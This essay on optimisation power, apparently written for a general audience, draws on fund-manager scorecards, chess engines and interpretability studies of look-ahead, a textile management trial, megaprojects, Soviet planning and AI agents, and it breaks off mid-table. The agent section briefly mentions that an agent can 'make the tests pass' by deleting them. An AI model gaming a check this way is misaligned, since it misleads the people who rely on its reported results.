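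Both sides have a financial interest in the result. S&P Dow Jones Indices earns fees from index funds, and the association's council of active managers supported the study. But even by the critics' figure, more than half of the money in share funds trailed index funds. Morningstar's *Active fund manager success rates ticked up* (2026), which also compares active funds with real index funds, found that just over 40% of active funds survived and beat them in the year to June 2026. Among funds that buy fast-growing large companies, only 5% did so over ten years. Over twenty years, fewer than 1% of those funds beat index funds and 66% closed, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026* (2026).

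Many fund managers would trail the market even if all of them were highly skilled. Before costs, investors in a market together earn what the market earns, so one can beat it only if another falls behind. A few shares with very large gains can also leave most investors below the average. If four shares rise by 10% and a fifth by 60%, an equally weighted index of the five rises by 20%, and anyone who picks one share at random has an 80% chance of trailing it.

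Most fund managers fail the stand-in test in its current form, because a saver who knows about index funds would have done better with the same money. But index funds do well because their buyers get prices that other people have worked to make accurate, without paying for that work. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that prices can't reflect all useful information if it is expensive to gather, since nobody would then earn anything by gathering it. If every saver bought the index, index funds would have no other investors' research to rely on.

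### Telling skill from luck

The commenter's example was a *successful* trader, but traders can succeed by luck. If 1,024 people guess at random whether the market will rise or fall each year, on average one of them will be right ten years running. Picking that person afterwards is another case of choosing the target in hindsight. A fair test requires choosing the trader before the results are known.

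One way to tell skill from luck is to see whether last year's winners win again. If results were pure luck, a fund in the top half would have an even chance of staying there for another year, and one chance in 16 of staying there for four. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* (Di Gioia, Ganti and Malinowski) found that funds in the top half stayed there less often than this, and took it as a sign of luck. Persistence had improved a year later, but *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues) still called it "fleeting".

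The test can miss skill. A manager who does well attracts new money, and the larger fund places larger orders, which push prices up when it buys and down when it sells. The fund may grow until the cost of trading on the manager's good ideas cancels the gains. Its returns will then look ordinary, though the manager is as skilled as before.

Modest skill also takes a long time to detect. Suppose a manager beats the index by an average of two percentage points a year, but typically lands six points above or below that average in any given year. It would take 36 years, by which time most managers have retired, for the average lead to reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for taking a result seriously. If a trader's lead averaged twenty points and varied by ten, five years would be enough to show skill, even if the trader had been picked as the best of 10,000.

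A trader as good as the one the commenter had in mind should be easy to recognise, and an ordinary adult with a computer could not match their record. The scorecards can't rule out such traders, because they cover public funds and conventional accounts but not hedge funds. They do make it unlikely that the typical professional is that good. The commenter's claim is easiest to defend if it is limited to a few traders, chosen for reasons other than their winnings.

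### The other people looking

In trading, the best choice can change because other traders find it first. A bacterium growing on glycerol doesn't have this problem, since the best settings for its enzymes on a given supply of food stay the same from week to week, even if other bacteria have already found them.

If a share reliably rose every Monday, people would buy it on Friday as soon as they noticed, which would raise Friday's price and remove Monday's gain. The set of orders that would make money, which is the preimage the trader wants, shrinks because other people, some with faster computers, are also searching for it.

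The profit from an order therefore depends on what rival traders think. A party game isolates this difficulty. Everyone writes down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others write numbers at random, the average is about 50 and the best answer is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best answer is 22, and if they have worked that out too, it is 15. Continuing this reasoning to the end gives 0, the game's theoretical solution, but a player who writes 0 will usually lose to someone who better predicts how far the others reasoned.

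In 1933 the economist Alfred Cowles published evidence suggesting that stock market forecasters couldn't forecast. *Measuring the Managers* (2026), from S&P Dow Jones Indices, recounts that professionals had come to dominate the market by the 1970s, when the consultant Charles Ellis described investing as a "loser's game". A professional who had once traded against amateurs now mostly faced other professionals with the same training and the same company reports. Most of the managers came out ahead in only three of 25 years.

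If the problem is hard because of rivals, managers should do better in markets that fewer professionals study. Results from the first half of 2026 hint at this, as only 35% of American funds that buy small foreign companies trailed their index. However, Ganti and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation. That index rose by only 6%, less than the others, so managers could beat it by also buying some larger companies.

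Competition also makes a trader's results a poor guide to the trader's ability. An analyst may understand a mining company better than anyone did in 1933 and still earn nothing, because a dozen others understand it equally well and the price already reflects what they know. The same analyst might seem brilliant on a problem that nobody else was working on.

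## Chess programs

A chess player, like a trader, competes against someone who is also looking for good moves. The choices are legal moves, and the outcome is a win, a draw or a loss. Unlike traders, both players can see the whole board, and the rules fix what each move does to it, so the only thing a player doesn't know is how the opponent will reply.

White needs a plan with an answer to every reply Black could make. Such a plan is in the preimage of "White wins" if it ends in checkmate whatever Black does.

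### Backing up from the end

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives a puzzle in which White's only winning move puts a knight where a pawn can take it. Black has to take the knight, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. The knight move looks like a blunder to a player who only counts pieces, but its purpose is clear to one who works back from the checkmate.

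When few pieces remain, a computer can work all the way back from checkmate. It first marks every position in which White has given checkmate. Then it marks each position from which White can move to a marked one, and each position in which every move open to Black leads to a marked one. It repeats this second step until there is nothing new to mark. Programmers have built tables of the results for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

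A full board allows far too many positions for this, so a program searches forwards from the current position, stops after some number of moves, estimates White's chances in each position it has reached, and works back from those estimates. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has two replies to each. The table gives White's estimated chance of winning, in per cent.

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
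|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| B | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 95 | 40 |

Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lower of its two numbers. White then picks the move with the highest value, which is B. Programmers call this rule *minimax* and call passing the values up the tree *backing up*. The best position in the tree follows C, but White can't reach it unless Black makes a mistake. C would be the right choice against an opponent who replied at random, with an average of 67.5.

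The program can reach this answer without all six estimates. If it checks both replies to B first, it finds that White can get at least 55. Once it finds a reply to C that leaves White with 40, C can't beat B, so it can skip the other reply to C. It can also skip the other reply to A once it finds the one worth 30, so four estimates are enough.

This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, never changes the value of the best move, and it saves more work in deeper searches. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) leads to 729 million final positions. If the program always looked at the best move first, it would need to evaluate only about 54,000 of them. Guessing well which moves are promising therefore makes the search much faster.

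### Knowing the result but not the moves

An amateur playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be almost certain of losing but can't say how. Anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves could play them and be as strong as Stockfish. The amateur can expect to lose because Stockfish is much stronger, and for the same reason can't predict all of its moves without consulting a copy of the program.

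Yudkowsky's test for an optimiser is whether attributing a goal to a system helps an observer predict the outcome. A coin that always comes up heads fails, because saying that it "wants" heads adds nothing. Stockfish passes, as does natural selection. If Stockfish started without one of its knights, it would play different moves but still beat most amateurs. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky adds that the test depends on the observer's knowledge. A mind that could follow every calculation in the program would not need to call it an optimiser.

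The prediction is also weaker when the players are closer in strength. In 2018 AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played 1,000 games against Stockfish. According to Scientific American, AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. An observer who knew both programs well could have confidently predicted that AlphaZero wouldn't lose the next game, but a draw was the most likely result.

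The gap limits how well a weaker player can prepare. The amateur can study the moves that Stockfish seems likely to play, but will probably lose to one they didn't study. The gap also makes a plan hard to check halfway through. A spectator who hasn't found the checkmate in the puzzle can't tell whether the knight move is a mistake.

### Searching more or searching better

A program can make up for poor guesses by looking at more positions. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis told reporters in 2018 that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish roughly 60 million, according to VentureBeat. He thought a human grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 per decision. ChessBase's *The future is here* reported similar speeds, 80,000 and 70 million, for an earlier 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times and never lost.

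AlphaZero could manage with fewer positions because a neural network guided its search. For any position, the network estimates the chance of winning and gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the rule that this kind of search uses to decide where to look next. At each position it follows the move with the highest priority:

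priority = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result of earlier visits to the move, P is the network's probability for it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and there are two legal moves. The network gave the first a probability of 0.7, and 55 visits to it have averaged 0.55. It gave the second 0.3, and nine visits have averaged 0.45. Their priorities are 0.65 and 0.69, so the search looks at the second move next, although its average is lower. After many such visits, the program plays the move it has visited most.

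Stockfish has since adopted learned estimates too, and version 16.1 removed the last evaluation rules written by hand, according to its release notes. It still searches far more positions per second than AlphaZero did, over 500 million on the best hardware, according to the notes for version 18.

Elo ratings measure chess strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available game points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 one computer rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at 3444. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes three tournaments that Leela nevertheless won ahead of Stockfish, using a new network design that added more than 100 Elo points to its strength.

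Strong chess programs easily pass the stand-in test. Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old hardware, so a person who took over its side of the board would play worse. Giving that person a computer would help only if it had another chess program on it.

### Playing without search

A network can also choose a move without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish score about 15 billion moves in positions from human games, and trained a network to predict the scores. Their program scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score, without generating any of the opponent's replies. In fast online games it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which they called grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

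They also ran a tournament that shows how much search adds to the same network:

| | Picks a move in one pass | Evaluates the position after each legal move | Searches with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Networks without search have improved slightly since then. Monroe and colleagues' network reached a rating of 2374 with a single pass, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained Monroe and colleagues' network further by having it play against itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 points, but they warn that picking the best of many versions probably inflates the figure.

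They also avoid the word "grandmaster". Online ratings run well above those from games on a physical board, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of serious tournaments.

In a single pass, the network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move, but only 58% of those with a checkmate in five. Training it on puzzles alone improved its puzzle scores but lowered its chess rating by about 260 points, so puzzle scores are an unreliable guide to playing strength.

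Chess programs keep improving up to large amounts of search, with diminishing returns. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) rates one network at 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A chess network that picks its move in one pass might rely entirely on patterns in the present position, or it might also work out some of what comes next within that pass. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of this look-ahead in Leela's network with the search switched off.

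"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests Leela's network on about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because Leela's network solved them and a weaker one didn't. Each puzzle is paired with a slightly altered board that has a different best move but hardly changes the weaker network's output. Leela's network is run on both boards, and its internal activity for a single square is copied from the altered run into the original one. If this makes the network's answer worse, that square must have held information the network needed.

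The square where the player would move after the opponent's reply was unusually important. In the knight puzzle, this is the square from which the rook gives checkmate. Disturbing it in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Disturbing the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. This comparison leaves out the altered square and the destination of the first move, which were bound to matter.

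One connection in the network often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, and setting this one to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier reading the network's activity identified the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random settings.

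This is good evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. But the team chose puzzles likely to require looking ahead, and didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

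The network doesn't always play the move it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where the network seems to find the right move and then "forgets" it. The paper argues that learned preferences override the look-ahead. According to Miłosz and colleagues, the last layer often replaces the winning move with a safer one.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, gives researchers a more direct test for planning. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of what its moves do. They trained simple classifiers to read from the network whether the player would later enter each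 square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these readings formed a map of the network's plan.

They then changed the network's plan in 200 levels designed to offer a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and to point the first step along the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with an average of 27.8%, with wide variation, for random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they redirected a box in the same way and succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. Changing the first layer worked less well for boxes, succeeding 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random changes.

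Jenner and colleagues showed that damaging a network's information about a later move worsens its choice of the current move. Bush and colleagues replaced a network's plan with a different one, and the network carried out the new plan. This is stronger evidence that the plan controls what the network does.

The plans also seemed to grow from both ends, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Planning backwards from a target is literally working back from an outcome, and nobody had programmed the network to do it. The evidence for this backward growth comes from looking at examples, and is weaker than the evidence from the rewriting experiment. Bush and colleagues also found that the plans improved when they made the player stand still for five steps before acting. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a network of this type solves 4.7% more levels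 when it can process the opening position ten times before it moves.

A system without an explicit search may therefore still contain something like one, and its designers can't rule this out just by pointing to the code they wrote.

### Does a solved game need optimisation?

In 2007 computer scientists proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and produced a program that never loses from the usual starting position. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* disagree about what this program does when it plays.

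One commenter argued that finding the highest of many peaks takes a more powerful optimiser than climbing a single hill, even if the target is equally small. Yudkowsky replied that chess might seem trivial to a far greater mind. He added that the commenter's argument seemed to imply that playing checkers needs no optimisation power, because a program can now solve it "as deterministically as water running downhill".

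One respondent disagreed, arguing that a known solution may still have taken optimisation to produce. Yudkowsky then clarified that he does count the checkers program as an optimiser, and as the most powerful one possible for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient. He considered it irrelevant that its play is deterministic.

This fits his measure in bits, which depends only on the result, and no player can guarantee a better result. But the comparison with running water does point to a real difference in when the work happens. Proving the result took many years of computing, whereas a program that follows the finished proof mostly looks up its answers, like the padlock owner who remembers her code. Yudkowsky draws a similar contrast for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, but the machine had to search afresh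 in every game.

A later commenter noticed that bits also add up over separate games, so a program's total rises as it plays more, even if it never improves. The commenter suggested measuring its power by its expected score on a single attempt.

### Other games and the edge of the board

AlphaZero used the same method to master chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go, and beat a world-champion program in each (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). But it had to learn each game separately, which took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go on thousands of specialised chips.

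A trained network can cope with some changes to the rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested one on Horde, a variant in which one side has many pawns and no other pieces. The network won 14% of its games and drew 32%, compared with 24% and 41% in very fast games of ordinary chess. Opponents' ratings in the two games come from separate pools, so the results don't show exactly how much strength the network lost.

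Search is easier to redirect than a trained network. To make a program aim for a draw, a programmer can change the values at the ends of the search tree without changing how the program works back from them to a move. If a network estimates those values, it may need retraining, because a network that predicts wins isn't necessarily good at recognising positions that lead to draws.

All these targets are still positions in a game. The rules give the program a complete forward map, so it needs no model of anything outside the game, and its only choices are legal moves. A person who badly wanted to win might bribe the opponent or cut the power to the opponent's computer, but Stockfish's search tree includes neither action. To include them, someone would have to add them to the program's choices and supply a forward map that covers their effects, which the rules of chess don't provide.

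## Firms, states and rulebooks

A chess program can choose only among legal moves, but a large firm can hire a thousand people, buy a rival, lobby a minister or close a factory. Its goals, such as making a profit or finishing a railway, are often easy to state. But an organisation can have many options and still be bad at finding the ones that would achieve its goals.

### Ten wells or one good geologist

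Money, staff and legal powers give an organisation more choices. Skill lets it find the right ones.

Suppose one in ten of the possible drilling sites in a region has oil. A rich company that drills ten of them at random has about a 65% chance of finding oil. A poor company can afford only one well, but its geologist is so good that this well also has a 65% chance. Someone who knew only whether each company found oil could not tell the rich one from the skilled one without also knowing how much each had spent on drilling.

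Economists make a similar correction when they measure *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all the labour, machinery and materials used. According to Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, a plant near the top of a typical American manufacturing industry produces four times as much per worker as one near the bottom. After correcting for other inputs, it is still almost twice as productive. Better choices can't explain the whole gap, because some plants also have better locations or were lucky with their products. Savchuk (2019) reports that management practices accounted for about a fifth of the variation in productivity in a survey of more than 35,000 American plants. But a survey can't rule out that productive plants have more time and money for good management.

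### Seventeen weaving firms

An experiment near Mumbai gives better evidence. For *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues offered free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants and compared them with a control group. The experiment covered 28 plants in 17 family-owned firms, which averaged about 270 employees.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* that the consultants found 93% of the treatment plants recording defects in their cloth before the experiment, but only 29% monitoring them daily or by type, and none with a standard system for acting on the records. The consultants recommended 38 practices that are routine in American, European and Japanese factories, such as daily quality meetings and regular maintenance of the looms. All the plants received a month of diagnosis and advice, and the treatment plants then had four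 more months of help putting it into practice.

Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The team estimated that annual profits per plant roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000. The firms had missed these gains mainly because they didn't know about the practices or doubted they would be profitable. Competition hadn't driven the badly managed firms out of business, apparently because better-managed rivals lacked the managers to expand.

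These firms clearly fail the stand-in test. Outside consultants looked at the same looms and many of the same records, and chose better. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the consultants' time was an extra resource and the sample was small. The trial also tested whether firms could adopt known good practices, which is much easier than finding a strategy nobody has tried.

When the team returned in 2017, plants in the treatment group had lost about 40% of their original improvement in practices, though their output per worker was still 35% higher than in the control group. Plants were more likely to drop a practice if the plant manager had left or the directors were busy. Much of a firm's skill therefore seems to depend on a few people and how much attention they can spare.

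### A rule for every case

Most of the 38 practices were routines that staff could follow without working out each time what would raise profits. Organisations often turn good choices into rules like this. In the September 2021 debate, Ngo suggested that following rules might be about as natural for a mind as pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that, if so, books of regulations would work much better than they do.

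A goal that is short to state, such as melting all GPUs, can be very laborious to achieve in a complicated world. A mind that has the goal and understands its surroundings can work out what to do as each situation arises, while someone writing a rulebook has to work it out in advance for every situation. People write rulebooks anyway, in his account, because they don't trust an official to reason honestly from a goal, so they do the reasoning themselves and give the official the conclusions. To match a goal-seeking mind, the book would need more rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" than anyone could physically write.

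Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion, but a rulebook needs a separate rule for each combination only if each calls for a different action. E. coli finds food with one short rule because the local slope in food concentration is nearly all that matters. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where many facts matter at once and new ones keep turning up.

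Workers in a dispute sometimes "work to rule", which means doing exactly what the regulations require and nothing else. Output often falls sharply. Normal output must therefore depend on people using their judgement where the rules are missing or foolish.

Ngo accepted that reality is complicated in this way and said his original claim had been far too general. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, then defended rulebooks as being more about coordination than optimisation. People can predict and check a rule-follower more easily than a goal-seeker, so they accept some loss of competence, which he called a "competence tax", in return for being able to trust one another.

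A tax inspector told only to raise revenue fairly might handle unusual cases better than one who follows fixed rules, but nobody could easily distinguish a wise exception from one bought with a bribe. With published rules, a taxpayer can see that an inspector has broken them and appeal. This can make the rules worthwhile despite their drawbacks, which become serious when circumstances change faster than anyone revises the rules.

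### One project in 200

Rules suit work that repeats. A tunnel or a new computer system usually differs enough from the last one that somebody has to plan it by working back from the desired outcome, and these projects have written targets.

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in very large projects, has collected records of how often the people who set such targets meet them. His database covered more than 16,000 projects, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. According to the Next Big Idea Club's summary of his 2023 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, nearly 48% of projects finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), his colleague Alexander Budzier gave almost the same shares for more than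 22,000 projects.

The success rate of one in 200 doesn't show how far projects fall short, because a project fails this test if it misses any of its three targets by even a little. *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) gives average misses for 327 projects with figures for both costs and benefits. On average, they cost 53% more than estimated but delivered 89% of the expected benefits.

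Other researchers dispute how general the pattern is. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, studied all 138 major road schemes completed in England between 2001 and 2016. The median scheme went over budget by only 2.4%, and among the schemes with data on benefits, 93% were worth at least what they cost. Chapman also objects that outsiders can't check Flyvbjerg's data, whereas the road figures are public. The 93% doesn't contradict the 0.5%, however, because a road can be worth its cost and still deliver less than its planners promised. English roads are also fairly similar projects overseen by one agency, which gives its staff many chances to learn. This explanation fits Budzier's strongest warning sign for a cost overrun, which is a team that describes its project as unique and so stops learning from earlier ones.

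All these figures compare results with forecasts, so they don't separate bad choices from bad predictions. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) argues that the worst projects tend to get built, which he calls "survival of the unfittest". A government that ranks proposals by their estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, as happens in any search that relies on a flawed model. Promoters who want their project to win also have a reason to inflate its estimate.

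The people involved may also want something else more than the stated outcome. Flyvbjerg writes that politicians take pleasure in monuments, engineers in record-breaking technology, and contractors in large budgets. The Channel Tunnel between England and France cost 80% more to build than planned and earned half the forecast revenue, but a contractor whose aim was to be paid for digging it could still have succeeded.

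A project team can also find a plan that meets its targets and still fail because the targets were wrong. Budzier describes a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. The system started on time and won awards, but it didn't suit the business, and a new chief executive scrapped it fifteen months later.

### Planning a whole economy

Soviet planners tried to work back from desired outcomes for a whole country. In the late 1930s a plywood trust in Leningrad asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide several kinds of wood among machines that handled them at different speeds. The method he published in 1939 became *linear programming*, which Ibarra and colleagues later used to predict how fast E. coli could grow.

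A furniture workshop is enough to show how it works. The workshop has 100 planks and 80 hours of labour.

| | Planks | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table | 2 | 1 | 50 roubles |
| One chair | 1 | 1 | 30 roubles |

If the workshop makes only tables, it runs out of planks after 50 and earns 2,500 roubles. If it makes only chairs, it runs out of hours after 80 and earns 2,400. The best plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, which uses all the planks and hours and earns 2,800.

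With one more plank, the best plan would be 21 tables and 59 chairs, worth 2,820 roubles. The extra plank adds 20 roubles. This is its *shadow price*, the amount by which a little more of a resource would improve the best plan. An extra hour instead would allow 19 tables and 62 chairs, worth 2,810 roubles, so the shadow price of an hour is 10 roubles. These prices exist even if nobody buys or sells anything.

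Shadow prices let people make local decisions without seeing the whole plan. For example, a carpenter might propose a stool that needs one plank and two hours and is worth 35 roubles. At shadow prices its inputs are worth 20 + 2 × 10 = 40 roubles, so the workshop shouldn't make the stool. But the prices hold only for small changes. With more than 160 planks, the workshop could spend all its hours on tables and still have wood left, so another plank would be worth nothing.

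Kantorovich wanted to plan the whole economy this way. He finished a book on the idea in 1942 but could not publish it until 1959, partly because prices based on scarcity conflicted with the official doctrine that value comes from labour.

The size of the calculation was also a serious obstacle. A common estimate is that the Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products, while the central planners balanced only a few thousand broad categories. If a plan is computed by linear programming, a standard mathematical guarantee is that the work grows no faster than roughly the number of variables to the power of 3.5. At that rate, if a plan for 1,000 products took one second, a plan for 12 million would take about six million years. That figure is pessimistic, since most products need only a few inputs and modern software takes advantage of this. Faster computers would have helped a great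 deal.

They wouldn't have supplied honest figures. The workshop's plan is the best one only if the workshop really has the 80 hours of labour reported, and Soviet managers had reason to understate what their factories could do. A factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the next year, so a sensible manager hid some capacity. Planners working back from these reports would find the best plan for the reported capacity, which was lower than what the factories really had.

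The planners also had to decide what counted as success. In the workshop, someone had decided that a table was worth 50 roubles and a chair 30. A national plan needs such a figure for every product, and managers will pursue the figure whether or not it matches what people need. A famous Soviet cartoon showed a factory that had met its nail target, which was set by weight, by making a single enormous nail. Markets handle part of this problem by letting buyers refuse what they don't want.

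Central planning did better when the government cared about a few outcomes it could easily check, such as the number of tanks built or a satellite in orbit. It could then send steel and engineers to those goals first and accept shortages elsewhere. That takes less skill than getting millions of products right at once.

### Are corporations already superhuman?

Some writers think corporations are already superhuman optimisers. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations are intelligent partly because they have preferences and "a lot of optimization power". AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's category of *collective superintelligence*, which he reserves for groups far more capable than any that exist.

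The claim is partly true. No single engineer could design a modern airliner, but thousands can by dividing the work into wings, engines and wiring. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts that corporations are strongly superhuman at tasks that many people can work on in parallel.

A firm can also find choices that nobody in it thought of. Suppose a gym chain rewards its staff for reducing cancellations, and they keep whichever version of the telephone menu loses the fewest members. After enough rounds, the menu may become a maze that is very good at stopping people from leaving, though no one set out to build one. Like natural selection, this process needs many low-stakes trials with quick results. It doesn't suit a decision such as whether to buy a competitor, which a chief executive gets to try once and may not be able to judge for years.

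For decisions like that, a large staff helps much less. Arbital describes a hypothetical company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. The company could let its best player choose the moves, but it would probably not play much better than that person, and would lose to the world champion. Adding voters didn't deepen the search in a 1999 chess game, when tens of thousands of people voted over the internet on their moves against the champion Garry Kasparov, who won.

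Corporate strategy seems more like Go than like designing an airliner, because each important decision still passes through a few human minds and depends on what their colleagues tell them and what they personally stand to gain or lose. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of being sued. Arbital points out that outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a corporation is following, and that share prices often fall after a company does something stupid. By the stand-in test, corporations are far from unbeatable at strategy, even though one person would struggle to replace their engineering departments.

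Coordination may also limit how much firms gain when their members become more capable. Budzier told the Project Management Institute that generative AI raises individual productivity by roughly 40% but corporate productivity by only about 5%. These are rough figures from a podcast, and firms may just need more time to adapt, but we would expect a gap like this if coordination between people limits what firms can do.

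An organisation is much easier to turn to a new goal than a chess network, because its people can understand the goal and learn new work. In early 1942 American carmakers stopped making cars for civilians and turned to tanks, engines and aircraft, though the change took time. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan struggled badly at first and didn't reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944.

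## AI agents acting in the open world

A chess program can only choose moves on a board, but an AI agent with a web browser can send emails, hire people, run programs and spend money, so its choices include most of what a person can do from a desk. The outcomes are just as varied, from a repaired program to a shop that makes a profit. No rulebook gives the forward map from choices to outcomes, so the agent has to rely on what it learned about the world in training.

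### A strong chooser from ordinary parts

A *steering system* starts with a set of actions and a description of the outcome someone wants, and finds actions that lead there. A design from 2023 builds one from four parts:

1. A list of actions, such as everything a program can do with a web browser.
2. A predictor, which takes a state of the world and an action and returns the state likely to follow, with the actions that would then be available.
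3. A scorer, which rates how good a state is.
4. A planner, which picks the few actions worth considering in each state.

A short program passes the planner's suggestions to the predictor and the predicted states to the scorer, then repeats this from each new state until it finds one with a high enough score. A chess program searches in much the same way, except that it uses the rules of chess to predict each new state.

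Suppose the goal is a new garden shed by June, and the browser offers 100 actions at every step. Ten steps allow 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to examine. If the planner suggests ten overall plans, such as hiring a builder or ordering a kit, and then only the next step of each, the program has only ten sequences to examine. The planner therefore does most of the selection. The program could manage without a good planner only if it had a perfect predictor and unlimited computing power, because it could then try every sequence, like the loop that tries every padlock setting.

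None of the parts has to pursue a goal by itself, and the scorer could even be a person giving marks out of ten. Together, though, they make an optimiser, and improving one part can make the whole much stronger. If a predictor gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a ten-step forecast is right about 60% of the time. At 99% per step, a 50-step forecast is about as reliable, so someone who swaps in the better predictor can search five times as far ahead without changing anything else. Testing each part on its own would therefore be a poor guide to how strong the combination is. Training the models takes a lot of money and many people, but one programmer could write the code that joins them.

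A weakness of the design is that it also lets the planner carry out some actions for real during the search, to keep its predictions from drifting too far from reality. A chess program moves no piece until its search is over, but an agent that has emailed a builder can't undo the email. In Demski's terms, the search treats the problem as selection, but acting in the open world is mostly control. The design should work best where the predictor is good enough to make real trials unnecessary, or where someone can undo them.

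### Language models in a loop

Most of today's agents have a simpler design. A language model reads the task and writes an action. An ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, then the model rereads the whole text and writes the next action. There is no separate predictor or search tree, but the model may write out several plans and their likely consequences before it acts, which performs some of the same prediction and search.

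An agent repairing a program might edit a file, run the tests, see them fail, restore the old file and try something else. It can search by trial and error because saved copies let it undo every step and the tests quickly show whether a change worked. An agent negotiating a lease with a landlord gets only one conversation. This difference probably helps explain why agents became useful to programmers so early.

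These agents are easier to redirect to a new target than any system covered so far. AlphaZero needed hours or days of new training for each game, but the user of a language-model agent only has to type a different request. Specifying the target exactly is harder than changing it. "Make the tests pass" and "repair the program" sound alike, but an agent can make the tests pass by deleting them.

An AI agent without a separate predictor may still have a forward map from choices to outcomes, rather than running on habit alone. Reasons to think so include a theorem from 2025 and the chess networks that look ahead without any programmed search.

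### Reading the map from an agent's choices

Researchers use "world model" loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it covers learned simulators, video generators and several other things. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it precisely as an approximate probability for each state that could follow each action, which is the forward map for a single step. The paper proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must contain such a map, and that an outsider can recover it from the agent's choices alone.

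The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

The method relies on goals that offer two alternatives. Take the padlock whose worn latch sticks one time in ten, and suppose an outsider doesn't know how often it sticks. The outsider offers the agent a choice of two bets on the next ten pulls. If the agent turns on a red lamp, it wins if the lock opens k times or fewer. If it turns on a green lamp, it wins if the lock opens more than k times. A perfect agent always takes the likelier bet:

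| k | Chance of k or fewer openings | Chance of more than k | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | Green |
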